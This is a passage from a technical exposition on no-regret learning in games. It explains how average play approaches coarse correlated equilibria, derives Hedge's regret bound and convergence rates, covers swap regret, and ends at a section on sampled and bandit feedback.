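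Each player's average strategy is to play A half the time and B half the time. If they do this independently, they miscoordinate in half of all cases and each has an expected payoff of (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Always playing A still earns 1, so the gap is now 0.25. With two players, averaging the strategies does not change the payoff from a fixed action, because that payoff depends only on how often the opponent plays each action. It does change the players' own payoff, which depended on their choosing the same action at the same time. With three or more players, the payoff from a fixed action can change too, because the opponents' actions may be correlated with one another.

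Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, are an important exception. Let u be player 1's payoff, x̄ and ȳ the two average strategies, and c player 1's average payoff over the T rounds. Then

Reg₁(T)/T = maxₐ u(a, ȳ) − c and Reg₂(T)/T = c − min_b u(x̄, b).

Adding the two equations cancels c, so the sum of the average regrets is maxₐ u(a, ȳ) − min_b u(x̄, b), which depends only on the average strategies. The payoff u(x̄, ȳ) lies between this maximum and minimum, so neither player can gain more than the sum by leaving (x̄, ȳ). The average strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium with error at most the sum of the average regrets. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) credits this result to Freund and Schapire. In a general game the two players' payoffs do not cancel, so we have to keep the joint distribution.

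### Drawing a profile from average play

Average play is the distribution that results from picking one of the T rounds uniformly at random and having each player draw an action from their strategy in that round. Hartline describes a mediator who does this with a list of pure profiles, picking a round at random and recommending to each player the action they took in that round.

The list of strategies is usually much shorter than a table of the joint distribution. For ten players with ten actions each, the table has ten billion entries, one for each pure profile. A record of 1,000 rounds fully specifies average play with 1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000 probabilities.

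All the players must use the same round. If each drew a round separately, their actions would be independent and the result would be the product of their average strategies, which failed in the coordination game. Any correlation in average play that isn't already present within single rounds comes from the shared draw. As with any coarse device, the players must commit before the draw, because a player who learned the round could play a best reply to the others' strategies in it.

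### Unequal weights

We can also give the rounds unequal weights. Let round t have a weight wₜ ≥ 0, let W be the sum of the weights, and draw round t with probability wₜ/W. The proof goes through as before, and the gap of the weighted mixture is

maxᵢ maxₐ (1/W) Σₜ wₜ · [uᵢ(a, xᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵗ)].

Each player's weighted regret now has to be small. In the four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, giving the last round a weight of 0 turns a distribution with a gap of 1/4 into an exact CCE. Halving the weights of the first and last rounds does the same, because together they then count as one play of (Rock, Rock). But putting all the weight on the first round makes the mixture (Rock, Rock) with certainty and raises the gap to 1. A rule that keeps ordinary regret low therefore does not guarantee a good weighted mixture.

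A common choice is to weight round t by t, so that the early rounds, when the players know least, soon count for little. Zhang, Lerer and Brown (2022), in *Equilibrium Finding in Normal-Form Games Via Greedy Regret Minimization*, choose the weights during play instead. After each round, they compute how much the new profile would change every player's average regret for every action, then pick the weight that minimises the sum of the squared positive regrets. This takes little extra work, because the new profile's payoffs need computing only once.

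The method keeps the usual worst-case error of O(1/√T). In experiments on ten random zero-sum games where players drew a single action each round, its error after about 1,000 rounds was less than a tenth of that of earlier methods, even allowing for the extra computing time. In games that were not zero-sum, it also tended to find equilibria with higher total payoffs. However, some older methods did better when both players of a zero-sum game used their full mixed strategies in each round.

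Choosing weights in this way requires access to all the players' regrets, so it suits someone computing an equilibrium better than a group of independent players. With unequal weights, the theorem also describes a distribution constructed from the rounds played, rather than how often an observer would see each combination of actions, as it does with equal weights.

### Players who take turns

The theorem requires each player's regret to be measured on the same profiles that make up the mixture. This can fail when learning programs update their players in turn, which often speeds up learning in practice. Suppose player 1 moves from xᵗ to xᵗ⁺¹ first, and player 2, who is still playing yᵗ, then learns from the payoffs against xᵗ⁺¹. Player 1's rule controls regret on the profiles (xᵗ, yᵗ), while player 2's rule controls it on (xᵗ⁺¹, yᵗ). There may be no single list of T profiles on which both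 regrets are low.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, say that it is unclear in general how to extend the theorem to this setting. They do so for potential games in which the players use regret matching⁺. Under this rule, a player chooses each action in proportion to a running total of its regret, which is reset to zero whenever it would become negative. They show that the players' strategies move a total distance of at most O(T^(3/4)) over T rounds. Judging every player on the profiles (xᵗ, yᵗ), or their equivalent for more players, therefore adds at most O(T^(3/4)) to anyone's regret. The average over T rounds is then a CCE with error O(T^(−1/4)), compared with O(T^(−1/2)) when the players move simultaneously.

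For two players, we can instead include the intermediate profiles in the mixture. *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization* (2026) assigns probability 1/(2T) to each of the 2T profiles (xᵗ, yᵗ) and (xᵗ⁺¹, yᵗ). The theorem still applies. Player 1 now faces each yᵗ twice, once with xᵗ and once with xᵗ⁺¹, so the regret compares twice the payoff of a fixed action with the sum of the payoffs of xᵗ and xᵗ⁺¹. This quantity is called alternating regret, and a learning rule for players who take turns has to keep it small.

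### Exact equilibria after finitely many rounds

If every player's regret is zero or negative, the gap is zero or negative too, and average play is an exact CCE. The players in the coordination game achieve this after two rounds.

In an example from Hartline, two players play a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets −6 for a tie, and they take turns playing a best reply to each other's last move. Starting from (Rock, Scissors), they move to (Rock, Paper), (Scissors, Paper), (Scissors, Rock), (Paper, Rock) and (Paper, Scissors), and then repeat the cycle. Over the six profiles, each player wins three times and loses three times, for a total of 0. Any fixed action would have tied twice, won twice and lost twice against the same opposing moves, for a total of −12. Each player's average regret is therefore −2 after every full cycle, so their average play is an exact CCE even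 though their actions never stop changing.

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, found that a family of learning rules produces negative regrets in many two-player games. The rules adjust strategies gradually and use the last payoffs to predict the next ones. If both players use such a rule with suitably small steps for a number of rounds T that is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is small, then either they come within ε of a Nash equilibrium in some round, or both regrets are negative and fall in proportion to T. In the second case, average play is what the paper calls a strong CCE, meaning that switching to any fixed action would make a player worse off by at least some margin, which is larger the further the players stay from Nash equilibria. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers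 proved a similar result for the sum of the regrets, but the 2022 paper notes that the result for the sum implies nothing about convergence to CCE. The argument for individual regrets relies on having only two players.

No CCE of a two-player zero-sum game has a negative gap. The two players' average regrets sum to maxₐ u(a, ȳ) − min_b u(x̄, b). This sum cannot be negative, because u(x̄, ȳ) lies between the maximum and the minimum, so at least one player has a regret of zero or more.

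When players with vanishing average regret randomise independently in each round, their average play can approach a CCE that is not a Nash equilibrium only if their mixed strategies keep changing. Suppose the strategies converged to some profile x. Average play would then approach the product distribution of x. Because average regret vanishes, this distribution would be a CCE, and a CCE that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium.

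### An existence proof without a fixed point

The theorem also implies that every finite game has a CCE, provided that some learning rule drives average regret to zero against any opponents. The next section uses elementary algebra to prove that a standard rule does this.

Let all players use such a rule, and let μ_T be their average play after T rounds. By the theorem, the gap of μ_T is at most a number that shrinks to zero as T grows. Each μ_T is a finite list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The set of such lists is closed and bounded, so some subsequence of μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … converges to a joint distribution μ. The gap is continuous because it is the largest of finitely many linear functions of the probabilities, so the gap of μ is the limit of the gaps along the subsequence. That limit is at most zero, so μ is a CCE.

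The theorem ensures only that average play gets close to the set of all CCEs. Average play may not converge to a single CCE, because different subsequences can approach different limits. The argument also does not generally produce a Nash equilibrium, because μ need not be a product distribution. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, applying the same reasoning to the pair of average strategies proves that a Nash equilibrium exists, again without a fixed-point theorem.

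This proof has a practical advantage over the linear duality proofs mentioned earlier. Anyone who stops the process after T rounds has an approximate CCE and can find its exact error by computing the players' regrets.

### Every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise

Monnot and Piliouras (2017) prove a converse in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*. For any CCE of a finite game, there are learning rules with vanishing average regret whose average play converges to that CCE.

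Suppose first that the CCE's probabilities are all multiples of 1/K for some whole number K. The players agree on a list of K pure profiles, in which a profile with probability m/K appears m times, and play through it repeatedly. If any player deviates from the list, the others notice at once and switch permanently to an ordinary learning rule with vanishing regret.

If everyone follows the list, its frequencies match the CCE exactly after every K rounds, and any unfinished pass has a shrinking effect as T grows. Each rule also has vanishing regret against arbitrary opponents, including those who deviate from the list. While everyone follows the list, no fixed action can beat a player's own payoff over a complete pass, because that is the CCE inequality multiplied by K. An unfinished pass, including the round of the first deviation, adds at most K to the regret. After a deviation, the player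 switches to the ordinary learning rule, whose regret grows more slowly than T. Total regret is therefore at most K plus a term that grows more slowly than T, so average regret vanishes.

If some of the probabilities are irrational, Monnot and Piliouras approximate the CCE by one with rational probabilities, as closely as desired.

In the game from Moulin and Vial's paper, for example, the players could cycle through (A, X), (B, Y) and (C, Z), which would lower each player's regret by 4 with each cycle. The rock-paper-scissors players who always tie are another example.

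Given the converse, low regret alone implies only that average play is an approximate CCE. If a CCE gives the players terrible payoffs, or has them play actions that no sensible player would choose, some sequence of play with vanishing regret does the same. Monnot and Piliouras therefore study how well or badly players with low regret can do by asking how good or bad a CCE can be.

But the converse does not show that the usual learning rules can reach every CCE. The rules it uses require the players to know in advance which CCE they are aiming for and to agree on a list, which is far from the uncoupled learning that makes the original theorem attractive. Monnot and Piliouras call a related construction in the same paper "somewhat unnatural". A particular rule may well lead to a much smaller set of outcomes, and finding that set requires analyzing the rule itself.

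A related construction by Monnot and Piliouras makes the players' actual strategies converge to within ε of a Nash equilibrium, whereas listing profiles would only reproduce the right frequencies. The players first try every profile, then communicate their payoffs by encoding them in their actions, and then compute the equilibrium. From then on they choose actions at random according to their equilibrium strategies, so a departure is no longer obvious. They therefore test each other's frequencies in longer and longer blocks. When a test fails, everyone runs an ordinary learning rule for long enough to make up for any regret from that block. With probability 1, honest players fail only finitely many tests. Average regret stays at or below ε in the long run, whatever the opponents do. Low regret and convergence to a Nash equilibrium are therefore compatible in principle, but the early stages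 can take time exponential in the size of the game.

### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

The same averaging leads to a CE if the players control a finer kind of regret. A swap function φ assigns to each action a of a player a replacement φ(a), such as "Paper whenever I played Rock, and no change otherwise". A player's swap regret is the most that any swap function would have gained over the T rounds:

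max over φ of Σₜ [Σₐ xᵗᵢ(a) · uᵢ(φ(a), xᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵗ)].

If a mediator draws from average play and player i applies φ to every recommendation, the player's expected gain is the average of the gains from φ over the T rounds, by the same rearrangement of sums as before. The largest swap regret divided by T is therefore the most that any player could gain by reacting to recommendations. A joint distribution is a CE exactly when no swap function increases a player's expected payoff. This holds because a swap function can change just one recommendation, and the gain from changing several is the sum of the separate gains. So if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, average play is an ε-approximate CE.

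External regret is the special case in which φ replaces every action with the same one. It can be much smaller than swap regret. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, external regret never exceeds 1, but a player who replaced Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock would have won every round, so the swap regret is T. Average play therefore approaches the set of CCEs at a rate of 1/T, but a player could still gain 1 per round by reacting to recommendations.

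Blum and Mansour showed how to build a rule with low swap regret from rules with low external regret. The player runs one copy of such a rule for each of their m actions. In round t, copy a suggests a mixed strategy qₐᵗ, and the player chooses a strategy xᵗ that satisfies

xᵗ = Σₐ xᵗ(a) · qₐᵗ.

Choosing a copy with the probabilities in xᵗ and following its suggestion is then the same as playing xᵗ directly. Such an xᵗ always exists because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a random process that moves from action a to the next action with the probabilities in qₐᵗ. After the round, copy a receives the payoffs multiplied by xᵗ(a), the probability that the player gave to action a. It therefore learns mainly from the rounds in which a was likely, and its low regret ensures that no single replacement for a would have gained much. The player's swap regret is at most the sum of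 the m copies' external regrets.

This makes the approximation guarantee weaker for a CE than for a CCE. In Hartline's version, the bound on average swap regret is m times the bound on average external regret, and a more careful choice of the copies reduces the factor to √m.

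## How convergence rates are stated, with Hedge as the standard case

The CCE gap of average play equals the largest average regret, so dividing any regret bound that grows more slowly than T by T gives a rate of convergence to CCE. The usual starting point is Hedge, which weights each action by the exponential of its past total payoff. Its regret bound holds against any opponents, and the existence proof in the previous section still needed such a bound.

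### Hedge and its regret bound

Take one player with m actions. Let gᵗ(a) be the expected payoff of action a against the others' strategies in round t, and let Gᵗ(a) be the total of these payoffs over the first t rounds. In round t, Hedge plays action a with probability

xᵗ(a) = exp(η · Gᵗ⁻¹(a)) / Σ_b exp(η · Gᵗ⁻¹(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. The step size η is a positive number that controls how strongly the player reacts to past payoffs. In the first round all totals are zero, so every action has probability 1/m.

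Suppose driver 1 uses Hedge with η = 1 at the crossing, and driver 2 goes once and then stops twice, as in the earlier example.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past total from going | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Past total from stopping | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Driver 1's probability of going | 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.5 | 0.562 |
| Driver 2's action | Go | Stop | Stop | |
| Driver 1's expected payoff | 0.125 | 0.859 | 0.875 | |

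Over three rounds driver 1 expects 1.859 in total. Always going would have earned 2, so the regret is about 0.14.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, bound Hedge's regret by tracking one number, the sum of the weights. They work with losses, but the argument is the same for payoffs. Let

Φₜ = Σₐ exp(η · Gᵗ(a)),

so that Φ₀ = m. This potential is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the best fixed action:

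Φ_T ≥ exp(η · maxₐ Gᵀ(a)).

The potential also cannot grow much faster than the player's own payoff. In round t it grows by the factor

Φₜ / Φₜ₋₁ = Σₐ xᵗ(a) · exp(η · gᵗ(a)),

because the probabilities xᵗ(a) are the old weights divided by their sum. The right side is the average of exp(ηX), where X is the payoff of an action drawn from xᵗ. An inequality due to Hoeffding bounds it by exp(η · cᵗ + η²/8), where cᵗ is the average of X, which is the player's expected payoff in round t.

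To prove Hoeffding's inequality, let K(s) be the logarithm of the average of exp(sX). Then K(0) = 0, and the slope of K at 0 is cᵗ, the average of X. The second derivative of K at s is the variance X would have if we reweighted each outcome by exp(sX). Since X lies between 0 and 1, it is always within 1/2 of 1/2, so its variance is at most 1/4 under any weights. Integrating twice gives K(η) ≤ η · cᵗ + η²/8.

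Let C be the player's total payoff over T rounds. Multiplying the growth factors gives Φ_T ≤ m · exp(η · C + η²T/8). If we combine this with the lower bound on Φ_T and take logarithms, we get

η · maxₐ Gᵀ(a) ≤ ln m + η · C + η²T/8,

and dividing by η gives

Reg(T) ≤ ln m / η + ηT/8.

With a small η the player is slow to leave bad actions, which makes ln m/η large. With a large η the player overreacts to each round, which makes ηT/8 large. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln m / T), where their sum is smallest:

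Reg(T) ≤ √(T ln m / 2).

The proof uses nothing about where the payoffs come from except that they lie between 0 and 1.

### From regret to rounds

If every player runs Hedge with the best step size, average play is a CCE with error at most

√(ln m / (2T)),

where m is the largest number of actions any player has. To get the error down to ε, it is enough to play T = ln m / (2ε²) rounds. The best step size for that many rounds is simply 4ε.

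| Actions per player | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 3,466 | 346,574 |
| 10 | 116 | 11,513 | 1,151,293 |
| 100 | 231 | 23,026 | 2,302,586 |
| 1,000 | 346 | 34,539 | 3,453,878 |

Squaring the number of actions only doubles the number of rounds Hedge needs, but each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many rounds.

The required number of rounds does not depend on the number of players, because each player's regret bound holds whatever the others do and the CCE gap is the largest average regret rather than the sum. Each round does take more work in a large game, because the expected payoffs take longer to calculate.

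The constants in such formulas depend on the proof as well as the rule. In *Learning and Correlated Equilibria*, Hoefer analyses a close relative of Hedge that multiplies an action's weight by (1 − η) raised to the power of its loss. The regret bound is 2√(T ln m), which gives T = 4 ln m / ε². This formula has the same form as Hedge's but requires eight times as many rounds, or about 92,000 for ten actions and an error of 0.01.

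### Why no rule does better against arbitrary payoffs

Suppose an adversary sets each action's payoff in each round by tossing a separate fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Past tosses don't help predict the next one, so every learning rule has an expected payoff of 1/2 per round, or T/2 over T rounds. But the best of the m actions in hindsight will usually have earned more than T/2 by chance.

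The total payoff of one action has a standard deviation of √T/2 and is approximately normal for large T. The largest of m independent standard normal variables is about √(2 ln m) on average when m is large. The luckiest action therefore beats T/2 by about

(√T/2) · √(2 ln m) = √(T ln m / 2),

which is exactly Hedge's bound. Since this is the average regret over all sequences of tosses, at least one particular sequence gives the rule that much regret or more. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use this argument to show that nobody can improve the constant in Hedge's bound for all T and m.

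Hedge's bound leaves some room for improvement when there are few actions. The largest of ten standard normal variables averages 1.54, so the coin-tossing adversary forces a regret of about 0.77√T, while Hedge's bound is 1.07√T. No rule can guarantee an average regret of 0.01 against arbitrary payoffs in fewer than about 5,900 rounds, roughly half of Hedge's 11,513. Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret of Learning*, prove a version of this lower bound for finite T and m that has the right constant in the limit. Their bound is little help for small games because it is positive only if there are more than about 27,000 actions.

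With two actions, the adversary does better by tossing one coin per round to decide which action earns 1 and which earns 0. The better action then earns on average √(T/(2π)), or about 0.40√T, more than T/2. Thomas Cover found a rule in 1967 that achieves this value up to a constant, and *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) gives a fast rule with regret at most √(T/(2π)) + 1.3. Hedge's bound for two actions is 0.59√T, so it needs about 2.2 times as many rounds as an optimal rule to guarantee the same average regret.

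### Learning against other learners

The coin-tossing argument does not determine how fast players can approach a CCE in self-play, because each player's payoffs there depend on the other players' learning rules, not on coin tosses. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the other players adapt gradually, the next round's payoffs resemble the last round's, and a player who anticipates this may have far less regret than √T.

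Plain Hedge does not benefit from this resemblance. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, prove that for every large T and every step size, there is a two-player game with two actions per player in which at least one player's regret reaches order √T at some round between T and T + √T. Tuning the step size to T therefore does not avoid this regret. Three simple games cover all step sizes.

If the step size is at most of order 1/√T, one player can be indifferent between both actions and so never change strategy. The other player then sees the same payoffs in every round, and loses order √T before moving most of the probability to the better action. If the step size is large, the example is a game in which each player wants to choose a different action from the other. The players start with the same strategy and see the same payoffs, so they always make the same adjustment, and the large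 steps make them overshoot together repeatedly.

For step sizes in between, Chen and Peng use matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. In equilibrium each player chooses each side with probability 1/2, but the players' strategies drift away from this. By round T at least one player chooses the same side almost every time, and that side's lead is so large that another √T rounds barely change the strategy. During those rounds, one player keeps winning for a stretch of order √T rounds. This changes the running score by order √T, so the score must be order √T away from zero at the start or the end of the stretch. In this game one of a player's two fixed actions always has a total payoff of at least zero, so the player who is behind has regret at least as large as their deficit.

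The √T bound on Hedge's regret therefore has the right order even in self-play. Other rules achieve lower regret by predicting the next payoffs, and a later section covers them.

### Comparing rates

The conversion is the same for every rule. In the table, C stands for everything in a regret bound that does not depend on T, and C is 1 in the last two columns.

| Regret | Error after T rounds | Rounds needed for error ε | Rounds for ε = 0.01 | Rounds for ε = 0.001 |
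|---|---|---|---|---|
| C√T | C/√T | (C/ε)² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C · T^(1/4) | C/T^(3/4) | (C/ε)^(4/3) | about 460 | 10,000 |
| C ln T | C ln T / T | of order (C/ε) ln(C/ε) | about 650 | about 9,100 |
| C | C/T | C/ε | 100 | 1,000 |

The rule with logarithmic regret has a better rate than the one with a regret of T^(1/4), but it needs more rounds to reach an error of 0.01, because ln T is larger than T^(1/4) until T reaches about 5,500. A rate describes what happens for large T, and the number of rounds someone can run may be too small for the better rate to give a smaller error.

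In practice C differs between rules and often matters more than the exponent. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) gives a rule whose regret in self-play is at most 96√n(2 + ln m), however long the game lasts. For two players with ten actions each, this is about 584. The bound guarantees an error of 0.01 after about 58,000 rounds, five times as many as Hedge needs, and an error of 0.001 after about 584,000, half as many as Hedge needs. The 1/T rate gives the better guarantee only for errors below about 0.002. Actual errors may be much smaller than either bound.

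### Payoffs on an unknown scale

Rates usually assume payoffs between 0 and 1. If a player's payoffs span a range of width M instead, the variance in Hoeffding's inequality can be M² times as large, and Hedge's bound becomes

Reg(T) ≤ ln m / η + ηM²T/8.

When payoffs range from 0 to M, the best step size is √(8 ln m / T)/M, the regret bound is M√(T ln m / 2), and an error of ε requires M² times as many rounds as it does when payoffs range from 0 to 1. In the game from Moulin and Vial, each player has three actions and payoffs range from 0 to 7. An error of 0.01 takes about 269,000 rounds, compared with 5,493 for the same game rescaled to payoffs between 0 and 1. Rescaling doesn't change the game itself, but an error of 0.01 out of 7 is a stricter requirement than 0.01 out of 1.

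A player who does not know M has to guess it to set η. If the guess is K, the regret bound becomes (K + M²/K)/2 times √(T ln m / 2). A guess ten times too high or ten times too low multiplies the bound by about 5 and the number of rounds needed for a given average regret by about 25.

Tsuchiya and colleagues look for rules that converge quickly without the guess. They call a rule scale-free if it uses no prior information about the payoffs beyond the number of actions, and scale-invariant if multiplying all payoffs by the same positive constant leaves every strategy unchanged. Hedge with a fixed step size is not scale-invariant, because doubling the payoffs has the same effect as doubling η. Regret matching is scale-invariant, because it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so the constant cancels. Rules with regret of order M√T that need no knowledge of M already existed,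 so the open problem was to get faster rates without knowing M.

For two-player zero-sum games, they use a version of Hedge that predicts the next payoffs and sets the step size from the payoffs seen so far. The step size is a constant divided by the square root of

Σₛ (change in player 1's payoffs)² + (change in player 2's payoffs)²,

where the sum runs over past rounds and a change is the largest change in any one action's payoff since the round before. If all payoffs double, the sum quadruples and the step size halves, so the product of step size and payoffs stays the same. Each player's regret is then at most of order M ln m for every T, where M is the difference between the largest and smallest entries of the payoff matrix. Average play therefore has an error of order M ln m / T without anybody knowing M.

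Each player needs to see how the other's payoffs change, which players in a market would rarely reveal. Tsuchiya and colleagues describe a version for zero-sum games that does not require this information.

In general games, the players share an estimate of the payoff scale. When a payoff exceeds twice the estimate, they double the estimate as many times as necessary and shrink that round's payoffs by the same factor before learning from them. This keeps a single unexpectedly large payoff from disrupting every player's strategy. Swap regret is then of order U · n^(3/2) · m^(5/2) · log T, where U is the largest absolute payoff. Since external regret never exceeds swap regret, average play approaches both the CEs and the CCEs at rate log T / T.

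The players again share information about their payoffs, and the step size depends on T. The bound also grows steeply with m. A simpler scale-free method has a swap regret of order U√(mT log m). For two players with ten actions each, and ignoring the constants in both bounds, the faster rate's bound becomes smaller than this method's only after about nine million rounds.

### Play of unknown length

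Hedge's best step size depends on T, so the players must decide in advance how long to play. Suppose ten-action players choose η = 0.04 in order to reach an error of 0.01 after 11,513 rounds. If they play on with the same step size, the bound on the error is

ln m / (ηT) + η/8,

which falls to 0.00625 after four times as many rounds and never goes below 0.005. If they stop after a quarter of the planned rounds, the bound is 0.025, while players who had planned for the shorter game would have 0.02.

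An anytime rule does not need T as an input, and its regret bound holds at every T. The simplest one restarts Hedge in periods of doubling length, using the best step size for each period, but each restart discards what the player has learned. A step size that decreases over time avoids the restarts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use η = √(8 ln m / t) in round t and prove a bound about twice the bound for known T. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) uses √(4 ln m / t) and a shorter proof to get √(T ln m), which is √2 times the bound for known T.

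| Method | Regret bound relative to √(T ln m / 2) | Rounds for ten actions and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge, with T known | 1 | 11,513 |
| Falling step size, Chernov's bound | 1.41 | 23,026 |
| Falling step size, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound | about 2 | about 46,000 |
| Restarts in doubling periods | 3.41 | about 134,000 |

When there are few actions, part of the extra regret from not knowing T is unavoidable. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that with two actions the best anytime regret is about 0.65√T, compared with 0.40√T for players who know T. The best anytime rule therefore needs about 2.7 times as many rounds to reach the same average regret. With many actions the relative difference disappears. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (2026) reports an anytime algorithm by Cai and colleagues whose regret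 is √(T ln m / 2) times a factor that approaches 1 as m grows.

### Other conditions behind a rate

Authors often write a rate as a function of T alone and leave the size of the game inside the O-notation. Hedge's bound depends on that size only through ln m, which is unusual. Soleymani and Piliouras's comparison of rules includes one from 2026 whose regret bound is constant in T but grows as n²¹ in the number of players n, so going from two players to four multiplies the bound by about two million.

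Rates also depend on what the players observe. The bounds in this section assume full-information feedback, which real drivers at the crossing would not have. They see only whether the other car went, not how likely it was to go. The next section covers the noise that this sampled feedback adds.

Hedge's bound holds for each player separately, however the others play. Faster rates generally hold only in self-play, and some also require the players to agree on details. For instance, Dagan and colleagues prove a logarithmic bound for a predicting version of Hedge, but it requires all players to use the same step size, chosen to suit both T and the number of players. If one player does something else, the bound no longer applies to anyone. Some fast rules have no guarantee against arbitrary payoffs, while others include a safeguard. The one Soleymani and Piliouras add to their rule lowers the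 step size if the observed payoffs make this necessary, which never happens in self-play, and keeps regret at order √T against any opponents.

A bound may also cover only some of the rounds. Clairvoyant Multiplicative Weights has constant regret on a selected subsequence of rounds, so the equilibrium is the average over that subsequence. Dagan and colleagues note that its error is of order log T / T when T counts every round, including those outside the subsequence. Constant regret over all T rounds would give 1/T.

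All these rates concern average play, not the strategies in the last round. Hoefer gives an example with matching pennies in which the winner earns 1 and the loser 0. Player 1 switches sides in odd rounds and player 2 in even rounds, so they pass through all four profiles in turn. Average play gives each profile probability 1/4 and is the game's Nash equilibrium, with a gap of 0. But in every round the loser could have gained 1 by choosing the other side, so the gap of each round's profile is 1. Chen and Peng's proof shows that Hedge players can drift into a similar position. After many rounds, one of them may choose the same side almost every time, even though their average play is close to equilibrium.

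## When players see only sampled actions

Hedge's guarantee assumes full-information feedback and applies to average play, which is a mixture of mixed profiles. The empirical distribution instead describes the actions players draw from their mixed strategies, giving each pure profile the fraction of rounds in which they drew it. Under bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action they drew and must estimate what the other actions would have earned.

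### Realised regret

Let sᵗ be the pure profile that the players draw from xᵗ in round t. Player i's realised regret is

maxₐ Σₜ [uᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)].

The regret used so far has xᵗ in place of sᵗ, and we call it expected-payoff regret to distinguish it from realised regret. The conversion theorem holds for any list of profiles, so the gap of the empirical distribution is the largest average realised regret, just as the gap of average play is the largest average expected-payoff regret.

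To see how far apart the two regrets can be, fix a player i and an action a, and let

Dₜ = [uᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵗ)] − [uᵢ(a, xᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(xᵗ)].

Dₜ is 0 on average whatever happened before round t, because the players draw sᵗ from xᵗ, so the running total of the Dₜ is a martingale. The first bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the possible values of Dₜ span at most 2. Hoeffding's inequality, rescaled to that width, bounds the average of exp(ηDₜ) by exp(η²/2). Over T rounds, the average of exp(η Σₜ Dₜ) is then at most exp(η²T/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches λ is at most exp(η²T/2 − ηλ), and choosing η = λ/T gives the Azuma–Hoeffding bound, exp(−λ²/(2T)).

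There are at most nm pairs of a player and an action, so the probability that any of their sums reaches λ is at most nm · exp(−λ²/(2T)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no player's realised regret exceeds their expected-payoff regret by more than

√(2T ln(nm/δ)).

If all players use Hedge with the best step size, the empirical distribution is therefore an ε-CCE with probability at least 1 − δ, where

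ε = √(ln m / (2T)) + √(2 ln(nm/δ) / T).

For two players with ten actions each, an error of 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 247,000 rounds, compared with 11,513 for average play.

Players who see each other's drawn actions can get a better guarantee for the empirical distribution. If player i knows their own payoff function, they can run Hedge on the payoffs uᵢ(a, sᵗ₋ᵢ) that each action a would have earned against the actions drawn. Hedge's bound holds for any payoffs, so it already accounts for the randomness in the opponents' draws, and only the player's own draws add noise. This noise has a range of at most 1 per round and is the same whichever fixed action we compare with, so the second term of ε shrinks to √(ln(n/δ)/(2T)). The number of rounds needed falls to about 73,000.

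Someone computing an equilibrium can also estimate payoffs from samples and still output average play. In *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, Peng and Rubinstein (2023) have each player estimate payoffs in every round from on the order of ln²(nm)/ε³ profiles drawn from the other players' strategies. A union bound over players, actions and rounds shows that all the estimates are very likely to be within ε/4 of the true payoffs. The output is the mixture of the mixed profiles, so sampling then adds at most ε/2 to its error.

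### Two players tossing coins

Suppose both players in matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, toss a fair coin each round. Their average play is the Nash equilibrium, and each player's expected-payoff regret is 0.

Let A and B be the totals of player 1's and player 2's tosses over T rounds, with heads counted as 1 and tails as −1. Player 1 wins when the sides match, so always playing heads would have earned B and always playing tails −B. The better of the two would have earned |B|. Player 1's actual total payoff S has mean 0, so the mean realised regret is the mean of |B|, about √(2T/π) or 0.80√T. The same holds for player 2, with A in place of B. After 10,000 rounds, each player's average realised regret has a mean of about 0.008.

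The gap depends on the larger of the two players' regrets. Player 2's payoff is −S, so the regrets are |B| − S and |A| + S, and luck that lowers one raises the other. The larger regret averages about 1.66√T. After 10,000 rounds, the empirical distribution therefore has a mean gap of about 0.017, even though both players used their Nash equilibrium strategies in every round. The 99% bound above gives 0.069 for this game, about four times the mean gap. Later sections show that average play can approach equilibrium faster than 1/√T, but the frequencies of the sampled actions do not necessarily converge that fast.

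Players who cycle through the four profiles of matching pennies avoid this noise, but in some large games even the best-planned sequence of pure profiles must be long to approximate an equilibrium. Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria*, study how many pure profiles an approximate equilibrium needs in the worst two-player game with m actions per player. An ε-CCE needs on the order of ln m/ε² profiles, provided that m is large and ε is not too small. Since T rounds contain at most T different pure profiles, the empirical distribution needs at least that many rounds, whatever the players see and whichever rule they use. An approximate correlated equilibrium needs more profiles, on the order of ln² m/ε⁴, which Soleymani and colleagues prove cannot be improved. Neither limit applies to average play, because a single mixed profile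 can give positive probability to all m² pure profiles.

### Estimating payoffs under bandit feedback

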